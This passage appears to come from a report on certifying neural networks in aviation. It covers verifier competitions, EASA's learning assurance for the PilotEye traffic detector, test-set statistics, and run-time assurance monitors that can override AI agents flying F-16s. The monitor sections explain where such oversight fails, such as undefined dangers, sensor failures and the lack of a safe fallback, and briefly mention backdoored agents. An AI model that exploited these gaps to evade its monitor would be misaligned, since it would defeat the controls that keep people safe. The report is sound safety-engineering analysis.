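When the verifier adds these, x cancels and the sum is at most 1, so it no longer has to split the proof into two cases. The tools split into cases only where the lines are too loose to prove the property, and they process many cases in parallel.

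The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It proved all 18 properties set for the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. Each property concerned small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers, which have a more complicated design but fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Other researchers are adapting the older method to image networks, as in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026).

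Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but the results so far are modest. One such classifier in the competition labels 83.5 percent of small photographs correctly. For 66.0 percent of all the photographs, a verifier can prove that the label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2 parts in 255.

Verification works much better on small networks with measurable inputs. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that estimate how much life is left in an aircraft component. The requirements included keeping the estimate within a given range when the sensor readings are within given ranges. Seven tools answered all 62 questions about the networks.

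### Checking the verifier

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. A verifier that refutes a property supplies an input that anyone can run through the network to see the failure, but a reported proof usually comes with nothing comparable to check. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 main track gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. Reluplex could also give wrong results because it rounds its numbers to save time. The team monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results.

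For example, on the vision transformer problems, a tool called ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200 properties, including the 77 that the winner could not prove. ACT had given ten wrong answers on other problems. The designers of the transformer problems had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, and warned that the set might therefore miss faulty verifiers. We can't tell from the scores whether ACT's additional proofs are valid.

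A proof certificate would settle the question. It is a record of the proof, detailed enough for a simple program to check each step. For the two-unit network, the certificate would list the two cases and, for each, the facts that rule out a y above 1. The case x ≥ 0 needs four:

- y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
- ReLU(x) = x
- ReLU(−x) = 0
- x ≤ 1

Adding them gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1. The checker confirms that the cases cover every x and that the facts in each case add up to a contradiction. In a larger network, the certificate must also include the number to multiply each fact by before adding. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions is contradictory. The checker only has to multiply and add, even though a verifier may need hours to find the multipliers.

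Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network to prove property 1, so a certificate for one network might contain tens of thousands of cases, along with a justification for every tightened limit. That is too much for a person to read, but the program that checks it can be short enough for an independent engineer to read in full.

Katz and colleagues suggested certificates as a next step in 2017. Ladner and colleagues report growing research on them, but requiring them is still only a longer-term goal for the competition. The case for them is stronger now that AI writes verifiers. Two researchers built Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It gave no wrong answers in the main track, but a certifier relying on it today would have to trust a large program that perhaps nobody has read closely.

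A certificate would let a non-expert trust that a particular set of weights has a particular property, without understanding neural networks or the verifier. Someone would still have to confirm that those weights are the ones on the aircraft, and that rounding in the aircraft's computer does not invalidate the result. Rounding is a practical concern; the organisers tightened the competition's rules in 2026 because, under the old ones, a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Someone also has to decide whether the property is worth proving, and a pilot may be more useful than a mathematician for that decision.

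### Falling back on the table

Because the ACAS Xu table is a complete specification, a developer can require the system to agree with the table at every grid point, rather than only satisfy ten properties. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, do this with a design called a safety net. They train a network on the whole table, run it at every grid point, and store the correct advice for each point where the network's advice is wrong. In use, the system first checks this list of exceptions and runs the network only if the situation is not on it. The corrections are fixed in advance, whereas in run-time assurance a trusted monitor decides during operation when to override the learned component.

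The team built safety nets for two public, simplified versions of ACAS X:

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement between network and table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception lists | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The team trained and tested the network on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake. Here the aim is to memorise a finite table, so there are no unseen grid points to get wrong. A poor network lengthens the list but does not make the system less accurate at those points. Checking the system takes almost no expertise in machine learning, because a certifier with the table and the finished system can run every entry and compare the answers. At the speed the team measured on a workstation, running the 36 million entries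 for climbs and descents would take about half an hour.

The guarantee covers only the grid points. When an encounter falls between them, the system uses the advice for the nearest one, whereas the original design blends the values of the surrounding points. The turning version has 41 values for the intruder's direction. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so the system may treat an intruder as up to 4.5 degrees away from its true direction. Christensen and colleagues also describe a safety net from 2021 that avoids this gap. Its developers divided the range of encounters into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers, including Reluplex, to check each box as a whole. But the checks covered only one speed for each aircraft and one value of the time until vertical separation is lost.

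The simplified versions are also much smaller than the real system. In the turning version, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The team estimates that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points per network, so a real safety net would be considerably larger.

Agreement with the table is useful only to the extent that the table's advice is sound. If the engineers' model of an encounter assumes that intruders turn more gently than they really do, the table will contain bad advice and the safety net will reproduce it exactly.

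### Properties that nobody can write down

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs are already measurements. "The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" is a condition on one input. A comparable condition for a driverless car's camera would be "this is a pedestrian", but nobody knows how to write that as a condition on pixel values. Such a condition would itself be a pedestrian detector, which would make the network unnecessary.

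Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, note that safety requirements concern objects and the distances between them, while a camera network works on pixels. They recommend concentrating formal proof on the parts of a system whose correct behaviour someone can specify. They add that proving a property of a model is useful in practice only when that property is connected to the whole system's requirements. A proof about a pedestrian detector, for example, does not show that the car will brake in time.

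For image networks, researchers usually prove a weaker property, that small changes to the pixels of one labelled photograph cannot alter the network's answer. A proof for a photograph of a pedestrian does not cover the same pedestrian one step to the left, because that step changes many pixels by a large amount. Even the weaker property often fails. The 2026 competition included 45 such properties for networks that read traffic signs. The winning tool refuted 36 of them, and no tool proved any.

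A more ambitious approach places a second network in front of the first to generate images from a few meaningful numbers. One problem set in the competition does this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The combined network takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, so a property can refer to the aircraft's position on the taxiway. Nine tools answered all 60 questions. But the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate. If its training photographs included no snow, the proofs probably don't cover a snowy taxiway.

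## PilotEye: certifying a cockpit network by its data and development process

PilotEye uses cameras and a neural network to warn pilots of light aircraft about other traffic. Nobody can write "there is a glider ahead" as a condition on pixel values, so its developers cannot prove it correct the way Katz and colleagues proved properties of ACAS Xu. The European regulator, EASA, instead wants evidence that the developer chose suitable data, trained the network properly and tested it on images it had never processed. EASA calls this learning assurance and developed the method with Daedalean, the company that built the network.

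Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio for other cockpits to display, but birds and some gliders don't. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article in an American pilots' magazine, gives the example of a glider without a transmitter that descends into an aircraft's path. PilotEye is meant to detect the glider early enough for the pilot to turn calmly. The system supplements existing traffic warnings, and the pilot still decides what to do.

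### From application to takeover

Daedalean, a Zurich company founded in 2016, develops the network, and the American manufacturer Avidyne supplies the computer and the cockpit display. In July 2021, the aviation news service AIN (2021) reported that the two companies had announced PilotEye and planned camera systems that would also guide landings. That December, Avidyne applied for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. According to Future Transport-News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, the application covers many aircraft models, and the FAA is certifying the work while EASA validates it.

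The target date for certification has slipped repeatedly. Avidyne expected certification in 2023, according to Thurber (2022) in *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics*. Warwick later reported a target of the end of 2024 or early 2025 in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*. By June 2025 the target was the end of that year, according to AIN's sponsored article *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, gave the same date in an interview for Scerri's (2025) *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*.

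Regulators normally audit airborne software four times, looking in turn at the plans, the development, the verification results and the finished product. Delegations from the FAA and EASA made several week-long visits to Daedalean's offices and had completed two of the audits by June 2025. In October, AOPA still reported two completed audits, although the third had been due to start that summer. If the audits followed the usual order, the regulators had accepted Daedalean's plans and reviewed its development work, but had not finished reviewing the verification results.

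Destinus, a European drone maker, agreed in August 2025 to buy Daedalean for about $225 million, according to AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025). ASDNews (2025) reported in December that the sale was complete. Destinus (2026) promised to continue the civil aviation work, and it also plans to speed up defence uses, including navigation without satellite signals and seekers for interceptors.

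Neither the companies nor the regulators appear to have announced a certificate, nearly five years after the application. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay comes from the network, the new method or the business. Gouverneur told AOPA that nobody had tried the new certification concepts in practice before this project. Military customers may not have to wait for a certificate. Gouverneur told Scerri that the company is very active in "non-certified military markets", which it uses as proving grounds.

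### The W-shaped process

EASA and Daedalean developed learning assurance in two joint projects between July 2019 and May 2021. The first used a camera system for landing guidance as its example, and the second used traffic detection. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. Six of its authors worked for EASA and seven for Daedalean, so the company helped write the method by which regulators would judge its product. EASA had little choice, because few other companies had experience of the problem, and the report explicitly makes no promise of certification. Still, Daedalean's role is a reason for people from outside both organisations to check the method.

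Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side from testing small pieces to testing the whole system. Learning assurance adds a second V, making a W. The first V runs down from the requirements to training the network and back up to testing the trained model. The second runs down to implementing the model on the aircraft's computer and back up to the system's requirements.

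| Step | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Requirements management | States what the network must do, how well, and in what conditions |
| Data management | Collects, labels and processes the images, and divides them into separate sets |
| Learning process management | Before training, chooses the performance measures, the candidate designs and the way to select one |
| Model training | Trains the candidates, compares them and keeps one |
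| Learning process verification | Runs that model on the test set and studies its failures |
| Model implementation | Converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer |
| Inference model verification and integration | Checks the converted model's speed, memory use and accuracy |
| Independent data and learning verification | Checks that the data meet the requirements and that the team used them correctly |
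| Requirements verification | Checks the finished system against its requirements |

The developer needs three sets of images. It fits the weights on the training set and compares candidate networks on what engineers call the validation set, though certifiers use "validation" to mean something else. It keeps the test set out of both steps. Gouverneur described the same sequence to Scerri, saying that Daedalean collects data, trains the network, verifies it on a separate dataset, and then locks it, so the weights do not change in flight.

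EASA defines learning assurance as the steps a developer takes to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements, performs well on new data and withstands disturbances. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that this requires the developer to document the whole path from raw data to finished model, so that an auditor can tell exactly which data and which training run produced the version on the aircraft.

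PilotEye's data requirements would have to cover the kinds of aircraft, their distance, the background, the weather and the sun's position. Daedalean has divided the world into regions and sends an aeroplane and a helicopter to collect images over Europe and the United States, from deserts to mountains. The labels need as much care as the images. According to the sponsored AIN article, the network can detect an object from a few pixels, far less detail than the human eye needs. A person labelling such an image might overlook the aircraft, and the test would then count a network that missed it as correct.

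Cima and colleagues devote much of their report to moving the trained network from the laboratory to the aircraft. The aircraft's computer is usually smaller than the one used for training, so engineers may round the weights or simplify the network to make it fit. This can lower a detection's score from just above the warning threshold to just below it. To find such changes, the developer can run the original and modified networks on the same set of images. If their answers differ on 0.02 percent of the images, their error rates on the whole set cannot differ by more than 0.02 percentage points.

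### How many images a test needs

Among its objectives for learning assurance, EASA lists a quantified limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data. The simplest way to get one is from the size of the test set. Suppose the network gives a wrong answer on an unknown share p of the images it will meet in use, and on a measured share q of n test images. If the test images are independent random draws from the same source as those in use, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading result:

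probability that q differs from p by ε or more ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

The developer wants this probability to be at most 5 percent, which gives 95 percent confidence. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2ε²) = 3.689 ÷ (2ε²)

To estimate the error rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the developer sets ε to 0.001 and needs 3.689 ÷ 0.000002, or about 1.84 million, images. Making the estimate ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many images.

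| Margin of error | Images needed by Hoeffding's inequality | Images needed if the error rate is about 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 18,445 | 750 |
| 0.1 points | 1.84 million | 75,000 |
| 0.01 points | 184 million | 7.5 million |

The last column uses a standard approximation, n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ ε². Its sample sizes are much lower because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible error rate, including 50 percent, where test results vary most. A good network makes few errors, so its results vary less. A developer with 75,000 well-chosen images may therefore have strong evidence, and a certifier who insisted on 1.84 million would be asking for more than is statistically necessary.

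The size of the network does not appear in the formula. A network with ten million weights needs no larger a test than one with ten, because the developer fixed the weights before using any of the test images. Performance on the training images offers no such guarantee, since the training algorithm chose the weights to suit those images. A simple bound based on the training set has to hold for every network the algorithm could have chosen. With a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, there are 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible networks. The formula becomes

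n = (32,000,000 × ln 2 + 3.689) ÷ (2ε²)

For a margin of 1 percentage point, this bound requires about 110 billion training images, while a separate test set needs 18,445. Tighter bounds exist, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expect developers to combine such theory with extensive testing. But a separate test set is far easier for a certifier to understand and check.

### What the bound takes for granted

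The calculation assumes that the test images are independent, that they represent real use and that none of them influenced training. None of these assumptions can be checked from the score or the network's weights.

Video frames are not independent, because if the network misses an aircraft in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second and each encounter with another aircraft lasts 20 seconds. The 1.84 million frames would then come from about 9,200 encounters, or 51 hours of video, and the 200 frames from each encounter would show the same aircraft against much the same sky. It is more cautious to count encounters instead of frames. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points, 14 times wider than the margin based on frames.

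The second assumption fails if the test contains the wrong mixture of conditions. Suppose the network misses few aircraft against the sky but many against the ground, where they blend into the landscape:

| Background | Aircraft missed | Share of test images | Share of encounters in the mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 1% | 95% | 60% |
| Ground | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| Overall miss rate | | 1.95% | 8.6% |

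With enough images in the same proportions, the test would measure the 1.95 percent almost exactly, but the system would still miss more than four times as many aircraft in a mountain valley. An auditor with records of where each image was taken and what lay behind the aircraft could discover the problem by counting the images, and could ask for separate results for each background.

If test images leak into the training set, the test score is inflated. Suppose a network misses 5 percent of the aircraft in new images and none in images used to train it. If 60 percent of the test images had leaked into training, the measured miss rate would be 2 percent. The margin of 0.1 points would make that figure look precise, even though the true rate would be two and a half times as high.

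Developers can cause leakage without copying any files. If an engineer shuffles all the frames from a video and sets aside one in five for testing, about 96 percent of the test frames will have a neighbour in the training set taken a tenth of a second earlier or later, so the network has practically trained on its test data. Assigning each flight entirely to one set or the other prevents this kind of leakage, but an auditor can check this only by knowing which flight each image came from.

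Repeated testing on the same images also leaks information about the test set into development, though more slowly. Cima and colleagues warn that trying several models on the test set without careful control invalidates the guarantee. If the k models are fixed before testing, the correction is to replace ln(2 ÷ 0.05) with ln(2k ÷ 0.05). Testing 100 models on 1.84 million independent images then widens the margin only from 0.1 to 0.15 percentage points. But engineers often study the failures, retrain the network to fix them and test again on the same images. Each new model then depends on earlier results, and this correction no longer applies. Daedalean plans periodic updates as it collects more data, so regulators will need a log of every use of the test set, and sometimes a fresh set.

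A certifier therefore needs the data records even to interpret a test score. EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find methods for assessing whether datasets are complete and representative, how well models generalise and how robust they are. The team, led by Airbus Protect, tried promising methods on toy problems and then on three aviation cases: transcribing air traffic control radio, ACAS Xu and inspecting aircraft by camera. The project's final report, in May 2024, recommended a development process that implements the W.

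A representative test set goes out of date, and a pilot may fly somewhere it did not cover. Cima and colleagues therefore discuss monitors that detect images unlike those used in development. Such a monitor can warn the pilot that the system may be unreliable, but testing the monitor requires the kind of images the developer did not think to collect.

### Rules still in draft

EASA has so far published its approach mainly as guidance, most recently in the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024). Level 1 systems assist a person, as PilotEye does, and Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight. At first, EASA will accept only models trained on labelled examples before they enter service, and none at software Levels A or B. PilotEye, at software Level C, is within those limits. Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes* describes plans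 to go further. The company says moving from Level C to Level A would add verification steps but leave the implementation steps the same. EASA has not yet agreed on those verification steps, which may be the hardest part.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the notice is the first step in a longer rulemaking task. The public had three months to comment.

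Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules or logic. It also covers Level 3 (advanced automation), where the human user may be remote or absent. Issue 03 adds little for a system like PilotEye because it mostly concerns systems more ambitious than any EASA would currently approve.

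The joint industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also still a draft. EUROCAE has scheduled a committee meeting for 7 December 2026 and aims to publish the standard by the end of that month. It expects to publish the supporting information and the report on use cases no earlier than mid-2027, so the first developers to apply the standard may not have them. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries the standard will come too late to support its own rules.

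The FAA starts with individual products and expects standards to follow, whereas EASA writes general guidance first and then applies it to products. An applicant to the FAA proposes how to show that its system complies, and the agency records what it accepts in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace reached agreement this way on its cruising-altitude network, at the less demanding Level D. In its *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026), the FAA still tells anyone planning to use machine learning to contact its policy staff, and classes the subject as an emerging technology, defined as one with "no standards or guidance in place yet".

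This flexibility lets a company start before the rules are finished, but the next company cannot be sure that the same evidence will be enough. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. PilotEye is a useful test of whether the two regulators can agree, because both are auditing its network. If they don't agree, manufacturers might have to prepare two sets of evidence for each product, and Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft.

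### Process and behaviour

The FAA objects that the draft standard puts too much weight on process. A team can indeed follow every step carefully and still produce a network that misses gliders against a hillside. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that performed differently on pixelated photographs, but an audit of the process behind them would have given all 50 the same result.

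EASA replies that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it. When it proposed learning assurance, it wrote that the main challenge was to guarantee that training on samples "can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data", as Aviation Today (2021) reported. The method therefore includes measuring the finished model. Developers must set performance targets, test against them on independent data, and check both the laboratory version and the version that runs on the aircraft's computer.

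The leakage example supports EASA's position. Suppose two companies each report a miss rate of 2 percent on the same number of images. One put all the frames from each flight in either the training set or the test set, while the other shuffled frames from all its flights before dividing them. Only the records of how they divided the data show that the second company's score can't be trusted. The FAA partly agrees with EASA, because the evidence it wants includes proof that the data cover the whole operating domain.

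But EASA's reply does not fully answer the objection. Regulators accept a rigorous process for conventional software partly because decades of flying have shown that software developed this way rarely fails dangerously. Learning assurance has no comparable track record, and PilotEye was supposed to start one. Until there is more experience, good records of the data and development process should count mainly as a reason to believe the test results, and a product with poor test results should fail even if its records are good.

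An authority could also rely less on the developer's records by collecting its own secret test set. The developer could not have trained on these images, and the authority would need only black-box access to the network to run the test. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 independent images would be enough to estimate the miss rate to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. Collecting them would be expensive, because each independent encounter needs another aircraft in the right place. The test would also become less useful once the developer learned enough about the network's failures to train against them. A secret set would still be a good check on the few conditions that worry the authority most, such as low sun or aircraft below the horizon.

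### The people and access an authority needs

In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) advised each authority to set up a contact point or a group covering safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. It also listed questions to settle with each applicant, including what documents, audit access and test evidence the authority needs, what it can review itself and what it should send to an independent assessor. It did not say how many specialists an authority needs or how much they should know about neural networks.

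The answers should depend on the risk. EASA wants the effort to match the possible harm and how far people rely on the system. It also recommends early, informal technical meetings where the applicant explains the system's purpose, limits, data sources and the pilot's role before anyone discusses a route to approval. For a smaller authority, much of the practical work may be deciding whether to trust an audit by the FAA or EASA.

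An authority that does its own audit needs access to the data more than it needs a large staff. For the MLEAP cases, EASA asked for remote access to the development environment or copies of the software, along with the essential records from each step of the W. The PilotEye auditors visited Daedalean's offices for a week at a time, which should be long enough to examine a sample of the images. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong, an auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen images has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. A pilot could do much of this checking without knowing machine learning. The auditor has to choose the sample, because a developer could pick 300 correctly labeled images.

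Sampling the collected images cannot show which ones are missing. To identify those, the authority needs someone who knows where gliders fly, when the sun is low over the local airfields, and how hard it is to see a white aircraft against snow.

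## The AI-flown F-16: approving a learned pilot by limiting what it can do

The U.S. Air Force has let neural networks fly fighter aircraft since December 2022, but only on test flights. EASA wants evidence about how PilotEye's developers trained it, whereas the Air Force relied mainly on being able to take control away from the network. Either a pilot in the cockpit or an automatic monitor can do this. Engineers call the use of such a monitor run-time assurance.

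### Learning to dogfight

The work grew out of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 2019. In August 2020, DARPA held a contest between programs flying simulated F-16s. The winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one of the eight finalists, which was trained by reinforcement learning with a score for each simulated fight. It switched between several policies specialised for different parts of a fight. A pilot trained this way generates its training data by flying in simulation, so a certifier has no fixed set of labelled examples to audit. The data are also only as realistic as the simulator.

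The first real flights used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to imitate other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. The laboratory's own agents (the programs that choose the manoeuvres) flew the long-range engagements and DARPA's flew the close-range ones, all against simulated opponents. A safety pilot on board could take over. One official said the aircraft's "safety trip system" helped the team change an agent and fly it again within hours. The agents had to stay inside the test airspace, but the laboratory did not list the other limits. DARPA reported no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

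On 25 July 2023, the laboratory's agents flew the uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie for three hours over a Florida test range. They had trained for millions of hours in simulation, flown on the X-62A, and undergone ground tests with the XQ-58A's hardware, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. The Air Force said the flight proved a "multi-layer safety framework", but did not describe the layers or say who could intervene from the ground. The only result it gave was that an agent had solved a tactical "challenge problem" in flight.

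In September 2023, the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human. The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and that month (DefenseScoop, 2024). Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from meeting. A safety pilot could hardly notice and correct a bad turn in that time, so the protection had to begin while the aircraft were farther apart.

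The safety pilots never needed to switch off the AI during the dogfights. DARPA did not disclose who won, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, so the public results cover safety but not fighting skill.

### The monitor and the fallback

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain how to build a safe system around a controller that nobody has fully verified. The system repeats the same steps many times a second:

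1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as "push the nose down".
2. The monitor uses the aircraft's measured state to check whether the command would lead to a state from which the aircraft could not recover.
3. If the command is safe, the switching rule passes it on unchanged. If not, the rule gives control to the fallback controller.
4. The fallback controller flies a simple recovery, such as levelling the wings and pulling up, until the switching rule returns control.

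The F-16 fleet already has such a system, Auto GCAS, to prevent crashes into the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS predicted a collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller here was a human, but the monitor would work the same way with a neural network because it uses only the aircraft's motion and the terrain.

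### An altitude floor

Some monitors act gradually, by tightening a limit as the aircraft approaches danger. Let h be the aircraft's height above a floor it must not cross. The barrier condition says that the closer the aircraft is to the floor, the more slowly it may approach it. In its simplest form:

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, which is negative when the aircraft sinks, and α is a constant that the engineers choose. If α is 0.1 per second, the condition becomes

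sink rate ≤ 0.1 × height above the floor

Suppose the floor is at 18,700 feet:

| Altitude | Height above the floor | Highest permitted sink rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19,700 feet | 1,000 feet | 100 feet per second |
| 19,200 feet | 500 feet | 50 feet per second |
| 18,800 feet | 100 feet | 10 feet per second |
| 18,700 feet | 0 | 0 |

If the agent asks to sink at 80 feet per second at 19,200 feet, the monitor allows only 50. An aircraft that starts 1,000 feet above the floor and always sinks as fast as the rule allows will be at a height of

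h = 1,000 × e^(−0.1t)

after t seconds. That is 368 feet after 10 seconds and 50 feet after 30. It gets ever closer to the floor but never crosses it.

A real aircraft can't change its sink rate instantly. The pilot or agent controls how hard the aircraft pulls, which then changes the sink rate. When the aircraft is 1,000 feet above the floor and sinking at 100 feet per second, the sink-rate limit falls by 10 feet per second every second, so the aircraft must pull about 0.3 g more than in level flight. A fighter can do that easily if it is upright, but if it is upside down it has to roll first. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the basic condition is not enough to enforce limits on position, because the controls do not directly affect the rate of approach. The designer must use a more elaborate condition or have the monitor predict the whole recovery.

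Predicting the recovery also lets the monitor wait longer. Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 300 feet per second, needs one second to roll upright, and can then pull 4 g, which leaves about 3 g to slow its descent. Ignoring the angle of the dive, it needs

300 × 1 + 300² ÷ (2 × 97) ≈ 760 feet

where 97 feet per second squared is about 3 g. A monitor that switches to the fallback at the last moment could leave the agent in control until roughly that height, plus a margin. The barrier condition would begin to restrict it at 3,000 feet. The gradual method is gentler, but it takes away more of the agent's freedom.

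### What the certifier has to check

None of these calculations uses the network's weights, training data or test score, so the monitor applies the same limit to a well-trained agent, a badly trained one and one with a hidden backdoor. The certifier can therefore concentrate on the monitor, the switching rule and the fallback, along with the sensors and computer they depend on. These parts are much simpler than the agent, and engineers can apply formal verification to them. ASTM has published a standard for run-time assurance on uncrewed aircraft.

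The work also needs expertise that aviation authorities already have. A flight-dynamics engineer can check whether a 4 g pull stops the descent in time, and a test pilot can try to make the aircraft exceed its limits.

Developers can also retrain the agent without verifying the monitor again. That would help greatly in a programme that changes thousands of lines of code between flights, but only when the changes are to the agent. Kohler calls the X-62A changes flight-critical, so some may have affected parts that the team had to check again. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance should increase confidence in a system, not replace all confidence in its main controller.

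The monitor needs no training data, but it does need an accurate model of the aircraft. In September 2024, the X-62A carried a monitor called Guardrails, which Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. It repeatedly simulated a fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and measured how close that turn would bring the aircraft to a limit. It then blended the pilot's command with the fallback's:

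command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

The value of λ is close to 0 far from a limit and rises to 1 at the limit. If λ is 0.75 and the pilot commands 0 g while the fallback commands 2 g, the aircraft pulls 1.5 g.

A human pilot flew all 14 tests over five flights and deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and on one side of a line on the map, with a load between 0.2 and 4 g. The altitude and map limits held every time. The load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than they do in the model. Near the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot steered it down and Guardrails steered it back up. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. Guardrails did not prevent this, because the team had set no speed limit and had left changes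 in airspeed out of the model.

A hostile human pilot is a reasonable stand-in for a faulty agent, since the monitor handles commands from both in the same way. But a network might issue commands that no human would, such as reversing a turn many times a second, so the tests do not establish how Guardrails would perform with an AI agent.

### Where a monitor runs out

Run-time assurance works only against dangers that someone has defined. An altitude floor is easy to define, but the right height depends on the mission. A pilot escaping a missile may want to dive below a floor that would be sensible in training. Auto GCAS lets pilots choose between a normal safety margin and a smaller one for low flying, or switch the system off. An uncrewed aircraft would need someone to make those choices in advance, or another program to make them in flight.

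Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so it might cross a forbidden boundary to avoid hitting the ground. That is probably acceptable at the edge of a test range, but less so at a national border. The certifier would have to approve the order of priorities as well as each limit.

The monitor must also be able to measure the danger. If an F-16's navigation unit fails, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers made it stop intervening when a supporting system fails. This prevents a harmful recovery but leaves the pilot without protection. Avoiding another aircraft is harder because the monitor needs that aircraft's position. If it relies on a camera and a neural network, as PilotEye does, the certifier still has to examine training data.

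The system also needs a safe fallback. A car can usually brake to a stop and a small helicopter can land, but an aeroplane has to keep moving. In peacetime it can fly in circles while someone decides what to do, but if it circles within range of a missile battery, it may be shot down.

Even a good monitor can do harm by acting when it isn't needed. Auto GCAS had three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that pilots would not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot thought a single false recovery would make pilots turn the system off. Loss of trust is not a concern with an AI agent, but a false recovery in a fight could still lead to the loss of the aircraft.

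Engineers disagree about which kind of monitor is best. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering, or rapid back-and-forth changes in the controls, with switching to a fallback, and smoother control with barrier conditions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds chattering in barrier-based filters too, and argues that continuous blending, the method Guardrails uses, is hard to verify. It favours switching when computing power is scarce. The simpler switch is probably the better starting point for a certifier, even if it makes control less smooth.

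### From simulation to flight

An agent can obey every limit and still fight badly. This matters most in missile evasion, the subject of Have Remy, a project by Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Test Pilot School. Lockheed Martin trained the agents on billions of simulated missions, according to its *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026).

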